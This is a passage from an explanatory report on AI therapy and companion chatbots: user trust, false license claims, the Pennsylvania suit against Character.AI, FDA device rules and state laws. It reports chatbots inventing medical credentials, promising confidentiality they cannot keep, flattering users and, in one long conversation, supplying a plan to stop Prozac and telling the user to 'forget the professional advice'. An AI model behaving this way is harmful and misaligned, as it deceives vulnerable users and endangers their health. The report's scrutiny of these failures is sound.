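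In a second experiment, participants expected slightly more from the AI for stress at work, but far more from the human for severe recurrent depression. The AI was described as always available and costing 199 yuan a month, while the human's packages started at 50,000 yuan. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the preference was for an AI and how much was for a cheaper, more available service. In another experiment, telling people about the service's safety standards lowered their sense of risk. This finding is more relevant to the worry about borrowed trust, since a company can publish a reassuring statement without making its product any safer.

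A warning can have the opposite effect. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and emotions. The researchers randomly varied whether the description promised to protect students' data and whether it warned that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, therapy or emergency help. The table gives average scores out of five.

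| Measure | Neither message | Warning only | Both messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of relying on the chatbot too much | 3.10 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help when needed | 3.34 | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot as a supplement | 3.28 | 3.48 | 4.00 |

These effects are clearer than the modest and inconsistent ones in *But it sounded confident*. One reason may be that the warning was part of a short text that participants had to read, and the researchers excluded anyone who rushed or failed an attention check. Real users can click past a notice without reading it. The warning also made students slightly more willing to use the chatbot, perhaps because a company that admits its product's limits seems honest.

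Part of the overreliance score came from a question about delaying professional help because the chatbot seemed helpful. This question came closest to addressing delay in these three studies, but the answers were predictions about an imaginary chatbot. None of the studies measured how long people take to notice that a chatbot is harming them.

Researchers could directly test whether a therapeutic framing lowers people's vigilance. They could give every participant the same chatbot but describe it to some as therapy, to others as a wellness coach, and to the rest as entertainment. The chatbot would give gradually worse advice on a harmless subject, such as how to organize a desk, and the researchers would count the messages before each participant complained or stopped following the advice. If the descriptions made no difference, the case for lowered vigilance would look much weaker.

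### Better than what?

A maker can influence what people compare its product with. *Waiting for a digital therapist* points out that Woebot's website called it an "ally" and avoided the word "therapist", but also advertised that it had no appointments or waiting rooms. Self-help books have neither, so advertising their absence invited a comparison with seeing a therapist. The website also said that traditional care is not always available when people need it, so for someone on a waiting list, the alternative to Woebot became no care.

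Research on low-nicotine cigarettes shows how much a comparison can mislead. These cigarettes remain extremely harmful if people smoke them as they would ordinary ones, because nicotine is not the main cause of cancer in smokers. *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential* cites a national sample in which more than 47% of American smokers thought that smoking low-nicotine cigarettes for 30 years would be less likely to give them cancer than smoking their usual brand. Almost a quarter said they would be less likely to quit if shops sold only low-nicotine cigarettes. In other studies, people who were told that a cigarette was low in nicotine rated it as less harmful, whatever its actual nicotine content. However, most smokers in one American sample correctly disagreed that such cigarettes were safer.

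These are smokers' beliefs, and it is less clear that a flattering comparison stops scientists or officials from investigating. The safety of tranquilizers in overdose may have had that effect. A flattering comparison can also be correct, as it broadly is for adults who switch from cigarettes to vaping. "Better than nothing" is a reasonable hypothesis about a chatbot. Testing it requires a comparison group of people who get nothing, and such a group would have exposed Tansy. People delay the recognition of harm when they assume the hypothesis is true instead of testing it.

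### Critics and grateful users

If someone proposed withdrawing Jane's chatbot, she could reply that the alternative was a long journey to a therapist she could not afford. Critics of a treatment often hear this kind of reply. Similar concerns helped lead Tyrer to oppose a ban on tranquilizers and the FDA to grant e-cigarettes a postponement in 2017.

Such episodes are the main evidence for this mechanism, but they do not show that anyone failed to recognize a harm, since Tyrer and the FDA both knew what the harm was. Concern for people who benefit is more likely to delay restrictions after a harm is acknowledged, and some of that delay may be justified. Such concern would delay *recognition* only if people dismissed good evidence because they disliked its implications, or if researchers kept quiet to avoid seeming cruel. Either would be hard to establish from public documents.

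### When nobody has to collect reports

The case for the last mechanism is mostly legal. A product that regulators do not treat as medical can escape the duty to report adverse events, as with ephedra. The same is true of products that make no health promise, such as video games. But a wellness product's promise may attract people who are ill, and its maker does not have to keep track of them because the product is not labeled as medical.

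A duty to report would help with some harms much more than others. If Tansy caused a rare, striking symptom, a few dozen reports to one office might be enough for someone to see the pattern. If it made ordinary anxiety slightly more common, most users and doctors would probably blame the illness and send no report, as seems to have happened often with tranquilizer withdrawal.

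## What do AI therapy and companion products promise, and how are they used?

A chatbot company writes its own advertising and terms of service, but an LLM chatbot also generates descriptions of itself that nobody at the company reads before the user does. The makers of Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup, by contrast, wrote every promise on the bottle.

The makers of therapy chatbots come closest to promising medical treatment. Woebot was described on its website only as an "ally", but Slingshot AI launched Ash in 2025 as an AI designed for therapy. The makers of companion and general-purpose chatbots promise less. Their disclaimers are fairly clear, but the chatbots' replies are much less consistent.

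| Product | How the company presents it | What the company disclaims | What the chatbot replied about its credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | "The AI companion who cares" | Being a health care provider | Gave a false medical license number, once the user had told it that it was a doctor |
| Character.AI | Entertainment and role-play | "Treat everything it says as fiction" | A psychiatrist character gave a false license number |
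| ChatGPT | A general assistant | Being a substitute for professional advice | Did not claim a license |

The replies from Replika and ChatGPT come from tests by Spotlight PA, a Pennsylvania news organization. In *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*, White (2026) describes giving companion and role-playing chatbots a list of symptoms and asking for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) supplied false Pennsylvania license numbers. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

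Some of these results are less alarming than they sound. Replika at first declined to give advice and recommended seeing a health care provider. When it gave a license number after a user told it to be a doctor, it was more or less doing what the user asked. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" is more worrying because the character already existed, with more than 37,000 "connectors", and a user could come across it without having created it.

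### Pennsylvania's suit over "Emilie"

The psychiatrist character in the table is Emilie, whose profile on Character.AI read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A Pennsylvania investigator found the character by searching the site for "psychiatry". On May 1, 2026, the state sued the site's owner, Character Technologies, for the unlawful practice of medicine.

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the investigator wrote to the chatbot Emilie that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed that it had studied medicine at Imperial College London, had practiced for seven years and was registered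 in the United Kingdom. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave an invalid license number.

Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April. The complaint does not show how many of these users wanted help. Some were presumably just pretending to be a psychiatrist's patient, since Character.AI is a role-playing site.

The company declined to discuss the suit. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* that the site's user-created characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying", and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. In *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird doubts that this defense will hold up against claims as specific as Emilie's. The firm says a harder question is how far a company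 is responsible for characters its users create.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without evidence that anyone was injured, so the state does not have to prove that Emilie hurt anyone and could act without waiting for reports of harm. For the same reason, a win for the state would not count as the official acknowledgment of harm needed to measure recognition lag.

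Governor Shapiro's administration sought a preliminary injunction, which would bind the company while the case continued. Character Technologies then filed for bankruptcy on October 12. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but generally not a government's suit to enforce its regulatory laws.

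Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general sent the bankruptcy court a notice that described the Pennsylvania suit and listed conditions for any sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they wanted a buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists or doctors. In December a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) includes the buyer's commitment to high safety and privacy standards but does not mention the therapist characters. An injunction against the old company might achieve little unless it also bound the new owner.

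### Five conversations about Prozac

Emilie gave its false credentials in a single conversation with an investigator who asked about them. In January 2026, two consumer advocacy groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, published *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report on what happens when a user talks to such a character at length. It covers four therapist characters and one psychiatrist character, all among the most used of their kind on Character.AI.

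One researcher held a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five characters, posing as an adult with anxiety and depression who was taking antidepressants and was unhappy with both the drug and the psychiatrist. All five flattered the user and agreed with the complaints to some degree. Two eventually supplied a plan for coming off Prozac.

The conversation with the character labeled Therapist 1 went furthest:

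- At the 48th message, the user suggested stopping the medication. The chatbot asked about side effects and whether the user had told the doctor.
- Some 16 messages later, the user announced a decision to stop, and the chatbot praised the user's bravery.
- At the 68th message, the user asked if this was a good idea. The chatbot warned of withdrawal symptoms and recommended tapering slowly under a doctor's guidance.
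- About 29 messages after that, the user asked how to taper. The chatbot proposed going from 20 milligrams to 16, then 12, then 10, with about a week at each dose.
- Later still, the user mentioned that the psychiatrist considered the drug helpful. The reply included "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

Hengesbach and Winters conclude that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. The overall trend fits that conclusion, but the decline was not steady, since the warning at the 68th message came after the praise. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. ChatGPT's good results in Spotlight PA's tests may therefore not hold for someone who has been confiding in it for months.

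These five conversations show that this can happen on a popular site without technical tricks, but not how often it does. The researcher also kept returning to the idea of stopping the drug, and made no comparison with other chatbots or human therapists. A person who followed the plan and then felt worse might well blame the depression, much as patients and doctors did with tranquilizer withdrawal.

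Character.AI displayed two disclaimers during these conversations. A notice under the text box told users to treat everything as fiction. Therapist and psychiatrist characters also opened with a warning that the character was not "a real person or licensed professional", but this warning disappeared once the user began typing. One character's profile nevertheless described it as "a licensed therapist", and another's offered diagnosis and treatment.

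To put the special warning on therapist characters, the company must have had some way of identifying them. Its rules prohibit characters that give medical advice, and it could presumably have used the same method to find and remove those that broke the rules.

The company also emailed users to bring them back to the site. One email had the subject line "Therapy bot sent you a message" and a button leading to the chat. The company was using the character's name to promote its product, regardless of who had chosen the name.

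All five characters also promised confidentiality. One replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." But in its terms, the company reserved the right to distribute and commercialize what users typed. If the bankruptcy court approves the sale, adult users' chat histories will pass to the new owner. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company says that the buyer is acquiring a working platform, that users will keep access to their chats, and that no accounts belonging to minors will transfer. But the states had warned in October that the company had probably misclassified many minors as adults.

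### Meta's AI Studio and the Texas investigation

Chatbots' false credentials drew attention a year before the Pennsylvania suit. In 2025 a reporter spent weeks talking to therapist characters on Instagram that people had built with Meta's AI Studio, a tool for making custom chatbots. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes one that claimed a doctorate, board certification and more than ten years of experience. It gave a license number and offered to help the reporter check it. Most of the therapy characters, including some the reporter had made, listed similar credentials when pressed.

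Someone trying to deceive a user would be unlikely to offer help verifying a fake license, so the offer suggests that the model was imitating how a real therapist would answer. A user who doesn't check the license is misled either way.

In August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton began investigating whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had deceptively marketed their chatbots as mental health tools, with particular concern for children. Pennsylvania based its case on medical licensing, whereas Texas was investigating under consumer protection law, where the impression a product gives is central. Opening an investigation does not establish that either company broke the law. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) does not list Texas among the states that joined the October 2026 notice to the bankruptcy court.

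### How many people use chatbots for support?

Estimates range from one person in 25 to nearly three in four, mostly because the surveys count different things. The first two rows of the table come from the survey the Congressional Research Service cites, and the others come from research that Hengesbach and Winters summarize.

| Who | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | Using AI chatbots for emotional support or advice | 1 in 10 |
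| US adults | Using AI chatbots for companionship | 1 in 25 |
| UK citizens | Having used AI for emotional support | One third |
| Teenagers | Having used an AI companion at least once | Nearly 75% |

The teenage figure, from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, is the easiest to misuse because it includes anyone who tried a companion chatbot once out of curiosity, whether or not they were upset. A third of the teenagers found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real friends, which is better evidence of attachment but still doesn't measure mental health support. The British figure comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. "Emotional support" could mean help through a crisis or sympathy after a bad day at work, so the gap between the British and American figures may reflect differences in wording more than differences in how people in the two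 countries use AI.

None of these figures separates out therapy chatbots such as Wysa or Ash, but in the British research, people who used AI for emotional support most commonly used general-purpose chatbots. This is plausible given how many people use each product. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by late 2025, while Character.AI reported about 20 million a month. If only 1% of ChatGPT's users sought emotional support in a given week (an invented rate), that would be 8 million people, equal to 40% of Character.AI's monthly audience.

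Data on users' ages are poor even for a single product. According to the states' notice, which cites Kentucky's complaint against Character Technologies, the company had more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. That is about one in ten, but the true share was probably higher because the site relied heavily on the ages users entered. In November 2025 the company banned under-18s from open-ended chats.

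### Who supplies the therapeutic framing?

Much of this use involves products that were not sold as therapy, such as ChatGPT. Hengesbach and Winters cite one expert's estimate that the United States has an average of 1,600 people with anxiety or depression for every available provider. A chatbot has no waiting list and is often free, so someone who cannot find a provider can come to see it as a therapist even if it was never advertised as one.

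Other people also supply the therapeutic framing. Someone made Emilie a psychiatrist, and the model supplied the detail about medical school. Journalists and lawyers routinely write about "AI therapists". The law firm Alston & Bird used the term in the title of an advisory about a company that says it sells entertainment.

This complicates the hypothesis that a therapeutic framing delays the recognition of harm. The makers of tonics and tranquilizers wrote the promises themselves, so a historian can tell from the advertisements which products had a health framing. Judging by Character.AI's marketing, one would classify Emilie as entertainment. Pennsylvania learned otherwise only because an investigator talked to the character, and the next user might have received different answers.

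A company can also gain the trust people place in clinicians and avoid regulatory review without planning to, if users and the model attribute medical credentials to the product while the company disclaims any medical purpose.

Comparing general-purpose chatbots with therapy chatbots is also less informative when users see both as therapy. If harm takes about as long to recognize with ChatGPT as with Ash, that could mean either that framing makes no difference or that users see the two products the same way. To find out which, researchers would have to ask users, before anything went wrong, what they thought they were getting.

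## When does an AI chatbot count as a medical device?

American law classifies a chatbot mainly by what its maker intends it to do, so ChatGPT and Ash can be classified differently even though people may use them in much the same way. The classification determines whether the FDA reviews the chatbot before sale and whether the company must report deaths and injuries afterwards. By November 2026, the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to GAO. Every therapy chatbot that Americans could download was therefore a product that the law did not treat as a device, one for which the FDA had chosen not to enforce its rules, or one that broke the rules without the FDA acting against it.

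The test comes down to four questions:

1. Does the maker intend the chatbot to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness, or to affect the body? If not, it isn't a device.
2. Does it only encourage a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to any disease? If so, Congress has excluded it from the definition.
3. Is it a low-risk product of a kind that the FDA has promised to leave alone? If so, it may legally be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it.
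4. Is it anything else that meets the definition? Then the device rules apply in full.

### The definition of a device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, applies this definition to software for psychiatric conditions, including software that increases a patient's access to mental health professionals.

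At this stage, the purpose a product is sold for matters much more than its technology. A script as simple as ELIZA's would be a device if someone sold it to treat depression, while an LLM sold to help with homework would not be, even if it gave much better advice about depression.

### How the FDA can prove intended use

A disclaimer alone does not settle whether a chatbot counts as a medical device. The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR) defines intended use as the seller's "objective intent", which the FDA can infer from labels, advertisements, spoken or written statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

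Those circumstances can include the company's knowledge that customers use the product for a purpose it never advertised. The regulation makes an exception when a company merely knows that health care providers use its device in an unapproved way. But the exception covers only devices that the FDA has authorized or exempted from premarket notification, so it would not protect the maker of an unreviewed chatbot whose customers use it without a provider.

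OpenAI knows that many people discuss their mental health with ChatGPT. The regulation allows the FDA to use this knowledge as evidence of intent, but does not make it conclusive. If it did, almost any popular chatbot would be a medical device. Data & Society told the FDA that everyday use complicates the idea of intended use, because LLMs regularly function as mental health tools.

Emilie, the psychiatrist character on Character.AI, is a harder case. The regulation counts statements by the people legally responsible for a product's labeling and by their representatives. A user created Emilie and a model generated the character's claim to be a doctor, so it is unclear whether the company made that claim in the legal sense. The FDA could more easily attribute the email headed "Therapy bot sent you a message" to the company, because Character.AI sent it.

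### The wellness exclusion

In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it is intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's general wellness guidance explains how the agency interprets this exclusion and which other products it chooses not to regulate. Unlike the exclusion, which is law, the guidance is not binding and the FDA can change it.

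The FDA reissued the guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2019 version. The law firm commentary *Digital Health Policy* (Foley & Lardner, 2026) points out that the agency did not invite public comment first. Most of the changes concern wearables, because a 2025 warning letter to the wristband maker WHOOP had left companies unsure what they could claim. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the new version does not specifically address AI, although wellness chatbots were among the products whose status had become less clear.

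Under the guidance, a maker can mention a disease only by saying that its product "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" the disease, and doctors must generally accept that the healthy habit involved helps. Sleep and exercise meet this standard for anxiety, so an app that tracks them qualifies. "Talking to Tansy may help living well with anxiety" uses the permitted wording but would probably not qualify, because doctors do not generally regard talking to a chatbot as a healthy habit.

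A new passage in the guidance excludes products whose advertising, interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or offers treatment guidance. It probably applies only to sensors that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, because it appears in the discussion of those sensors and, read literally, would exclude the FDA's own example of the anxiety app. If it applied to all products, few LLM products could pass, since almost any LLM will discuss depression if a user brings it up.

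The product must also be low-risk. The FDA asks whether it is invasive or implanted, and whether it involves a technology that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The agency's examples of products that fail this test are all physical, including sunlamps, lasers, implants promoted for improved self-image, and devices that stimulate the brain with electricity. A chatbot could still fail on the question about technology. The FDA also advises makers to consider whether the agency actively regulates similar products, and it regulates computerized behavioral therapy.

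However, the exclusion that Congress passed has no risk test. A company could argue that even a dangerous chatbot is not a device, as long as the company intends it only to encourage a healthy lifestyle. The FDA would then have to show that the company intended something more.

### Three versions of Tansy

In *FDA Perspective*, FDA psychiatrist Guerrieri (2025) gave the November 2025 advisory meeting three examples of apps, in order of increasing risk. Tansy, the imaginary chatbot, could be any of them.

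| What Tansy does | Legal status | Review before sale | Duty to report deaths and serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress | Not a device | None | None under the device rules |
| Offers people diagnosed with anxiety a "Skill of the Day" for coping when they feel worse | May be a device, under enforcement discretion | Not enforced | Not enforced |
| Provides computerized behavioral therapy for a psychiatric disorder, alongside treatment supervised by a clinician | Regulated device | Required | Enforced |

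The middle version is aimed at people with a diagnosed illness, so it looks less like a wellness product than the tips do. The FDA chooses not to regulate it because the agency considers the risk low. It generally applies this policy to software that helps patients manage their own condition "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions".

Developers can easily meet that condition when they write every skill in advance, but it is much harder to meet with an LLM. Suppose Tansy sends its morning tip and the user replies that he has felt hopeless for weeks. Tansy asks about his sleep and appetite, suggests that he may be depressed and proposes a course of exercises. In a few minutes, it has gone from the first row of the table to something like the third, but without the clinician. The FDA classifies software by its intended use, so one conversation like this would not necessarily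 change Tansy's legal status. But if Tansy did this regularly and its maker knew, the FDA would have evidence that the maker intended it.

If Tansy is a regulated device, its maker has to register with the FDA, follow the agency's rules on labeling and quality control, and usually obtain authorization before selling it. The route to authorization depends on risk:

- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The maker must independently demonstrate that the device is safe and effective.
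- Premarket notification, known as 510(k), is for low- to moderate-risk devices. The maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
- De Novo classification is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no such equivalent.

For existing computerized therapies, the FDA also requires well-controlled clinical trials, software validation and a hazard analysis. By November 2025 it had authorized fewer than 20 digital mental health devices. None of them used AI, and most were available only by prescription. The advocacy group Public Citizen complained that even some of these had received only limited review.

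### When must a company report a death?

Suppose a user of the behavioral therapy version of Tansy attempts suicide and is badly injured, and her sister emails the company. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the company has 30 days to report to the FDA if information from any source reasonably suggests that its device *may* have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must report even if it has not concluded that Tansy was responsible. It must also investigate, and its report must include any relevant information it has, presumably including the chat logs.

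If the user had received only motivational tips, the company would not have to report the email to anyone. In practice, the same is true of the "Skill of the Day" version. The FDA encourages patients and doctors to report serious events involving devices directly, but they are unlikely to have the logs and may not know that the FDA would be interested.

This is the clearest way a wellness label could lengthen recognition lag. The reporting duty would still not reveal every harm. A maker must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again, but ordinary worsening of anxiety would rarely meet either standard.

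### The advisory committee's depression chatbot

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription LLM that imitates a human therapist. The patient was an adult with major depressive disorder who had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software at home. The FDA then asked what would change if the product were sold without a prescription, made the diagnosis itself, covered several conditions related to sadness, or were used by a child.

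FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records broad agreement that the prescription version could shorten waits and reach people who had no therapist. The chatbot might also identify patients who needed more care. Committee members worried that it could miss signs of suicide risk, give dangerous advice or be overused, and that the model could change after approval. They wanted trials to compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list and to count how often it missed a safety problem. They also wanted clear ways for patients and clinicians to report adverse events after release.

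The committee was much more cautious about selling the chatbot without a prescription. It would consider this only for people already diagnosed with mild depression, and only with long-term safety data. The psychiatrist Wayne Goodman told his colleagues that the proposal "would make me very nervous" (Craven, 2025, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*). The committee thought a chatbot that also made the diagnosis would be even riskier, because current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thinking. When the discussion turned to children, the chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

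The committee was judging a hypothetical product, while similar ones were already available without a prescription. One member, Jessica Jackson of Mental Health America, said that the nonprescription product sounded more like a wellness app, and that the FDA would have to define therapy before regulating it. Bhatt had opened the meeting by excluding broadly available AI tools, so the committee did not advise on ChatGPT, which many more people use.

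Slingshot AI's psychologist, Hull, also spoke at the meeting. He described Ash as an app for stress and relationship problems, said it repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them, and urged the committee to affirm that such wellness products could remain low-risk under existing policy. Yet Slingshot had launched Ash that summer as an AI designed for therapy. Whatever the company's reasons, presenting Ash to the public as therapy and to the regulator as a wellness product could help it gain the trust people place in therapy while avoiding review.

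Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group, told the committee that the boundary was flawed because someone with mild problems can quickly be in crisis. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned that once the FDA has authorized an autonomous chatbot, its maker may use that decision to defend itself against people the chatbot has harmed.

### The 2026 discussion paper

The committee's advice did not bind the FDA, and the wellness guidance the agency issued two months later left the status of chatbots unresolved. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the discussion paper changes no policy and leaves open whether its ideas would fit within existing law.

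The paper proposes judging risk on two scales: how strongly the software directs the user or acts without them, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer (Covington, 2026). Tansy would score low on both if it suggested a walk, but high on both if it told a user to stop taking an antidepressant, so the same program's risk could vary from one reply to the next.

The FDA also suggests testing LLMs through a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on the training of doctors. Reviewers have traditionally checked software on a representative sample of possible inputs and outputs, but the agency recognizes that an LLM may have too many possible conversations for this to be practical, according to RAPS (2026), a professional association for regulatory specialists. Under the new approach, a developer would first test the model on benchmarks and then confirm the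 results in clinical use, according to the law firm Katten (2026). Companies might also have to monitor both their own product and the general-purpose model underneath it, which another company may update.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments by the October 19 deadline. The proposals could make it easier to authorize a therapy chatbot, but they would do less about chatbots whose makers say they are not selling a medical device.

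### Why did Woebot close?

Woebot's maker sought FDA authorization for a product. In 2021 the FDA gave the company's program for postpartum depression a "breakthrough device" designation, which speeds up review but does not guarantee authorization. The company shut down the Woebot app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and that AI was moving faster than the regulators.

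Ash launched a few weeks later without FDA authorization. On the face of it, the company that sought review failed, while the one that called its product a wellness product went ahead. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) also notes that many AI companies present their products as general wellness products to avoid FDA regulation.

But Woebot's case is weaker evidence against regulation than it seems. Darcy had an interest in blaming regulation. The rules prevented her company from selling the app as a treatment for depression but did not force the app to close, since the company had offered it for years without authorization. By 2025 Woebot, whose replies were scripted, also had to compete with ChatGPT, which was free and could discuss far more topics. Authorization does not guarantee commercial success either. Pear Therapeutics obtained it for apps that treated addiction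 and insomnia, then went bankrupt in 2023 after many insurers declined to pay for them.

Authorization can also help a company get insurance coverage. Bradley Karlin, an official at a federal health research agency, told the committee that insurers tend to favor FDA-cleared prescription products and do not yet cover standalone chatbots. Medicare began paying for some authorized behavioral therapy software in 2025. A company that sells to hospitals and insurers may therefore find review worth the cost.

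For a company that sells directly to the public, the rules seem to reward avoiding medical claims. A company that avoids them can start earning money immediately instead of after years of trials, and it has no duty to report injuries. This conclusion rests mainly on the rules themselves, so it would hold even if Woebot had closed for some other reason. It does not follow that the FDA should simply be stricter, because cheaper and faster review would also make avoiding medical claims less attractive. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed the experimental therapy chatbot Therabot, warned the committee against allowing such products only by prescription or for one diagnosis at a time.

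### Deceptive claims

A company that avoids FDA regulation is still subject to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive advertising for almost any product. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive, and it expects companies to have sound scientific evidence before they make a health claim.

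The FTC has used these powers against software companies. In 2016 the makers of Lumosity, a brain-training program, paid $2 million to settle charges that they had no good evidence for claims that its games improved performance at work and delayed cognitive decline. In 2025 the agency finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot advertised as a therapist.

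The FTC is better placed to act against false promises than to detect hidden harms. It does not review chatbots before sale, and companies have no general duty to report injuries to it. Vague promises such as "feel like yourself again" are also hard to disprove. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such orders can uncover undisclosed complaints, but they do not establish that any product caused harm.

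### States that reserve therapy for people

States license therapists, and some have used this power to keep AI out of the profession. Becker's, a trade publication for hospital executives, counts seven states that ban or restrict AI therapy. The total depends on what counts as a ban, because the statutes prohibit quite different things:

- Illinois, in a law signed in August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.
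- Nevada prohibits companies from representing that an AI can provide professional mental health care, and from supplying one specifically programmed to do so.
- Utah allows mental health chatbots, but regulates their advertising, their use of personal data and what they tell users about themselves.
- California prohibits AI products from implying that they hold a health care license. It does not prohibit a chatbot from offering emotional support.

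Only the Illinois and Nevada laws clearly reserve therapy for people. California's law would apply to a chatbot that claims to be a licensed psychiatrist, as Emilie did, but not to one that gives the same advice without claiming a license. Other state laws on crisis protocols and disclosure regulate how chatbots behave but do not restrict who may provide therapy.

Even the Illinois law exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so a company may be able to keep selling its chatbot by changing how it describes it. Nevada's law refers to specific programming, which makes it easier to apply to a therapy chatbot than to ChatGPT. As with the FDA's rules, a maker can reduce its legal risk by promising less, whether or not users change how they use the product.

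Older laws against practicing medicine without a license depend less on marketing. Pennsylvania used one against Character.AI. A private lawsuit covered in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026) accuses OpenAI of violating California law because ChatGPT advised a man on treating his mental health problems. If courts accept that theory, a company could break the law through what its general-purpose chatbot tells one user, even if it advertised no medical purpose.

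Congress could override some of these laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt much state regulation of AI, while leaving states free to enforce general laws that protect children. The Illinois law would presumably be more vulnerable to preemption than a medical licensing statute that does not mention AI.

### The European Union and Britain

The European Union also classifies software by its purpose, and its Medical Device Regulation excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. The regulation defines a product's intended purpose by what the maker states in labels, instructions, advertising and its clinical evaluation. Design and known use can also count under the American test, so in theory an EU company has an even better chance of avoiding review by choosing its words carefully.

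The EU rules are demanding once software counts as a device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. Makers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident and 10 days to report a death, compared with 30 days for either in the United States.

Great Britain still bases its rules on older EU law, which puts much software in class I, where makers can certify their own products. Its regulator's 2025 guidance on digital mental health products is based on both the software's purpose and how much it does. A page of static advice is less likely to be a device than a program that tailors treatment to the user. Since June 2025, makers have also had to report serious incidents within 15 days.

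Britain already has a mental health chatbot certified as a medical device. Limbic Access, which obtained class IIa certification in 2023, questions people who refer themselves to the National Health Service for talking therapy and helps clinicians assess them. Its role is narrower than that of Woebot or Ash because a human therapist provides the treatment.

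## What do trials show about the benefits?

People who use a therapy chatbot for a few weeks usually report somewhat less depression afterwards than similar people who got no help. Enough researchers have found this that it is probably true. The evidence that a chatbot works better than a workbook or ChatGPT is much weaker. Researchers have rarely followed users for more than three months.

Almost all of these results come from questionnaires that participants fill in themselves. The PHQ-9 scores depression from 0 to 27 and the GAD-7 scores anxiety from 0 to 21, and higher scores mean worse symptoms. To compare trials, researchers calculate an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve,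 an effect size of 0.3 means that the average user does better than about 62% of the control group, and 0.8 means better than about 79%.

### Why the control group matters

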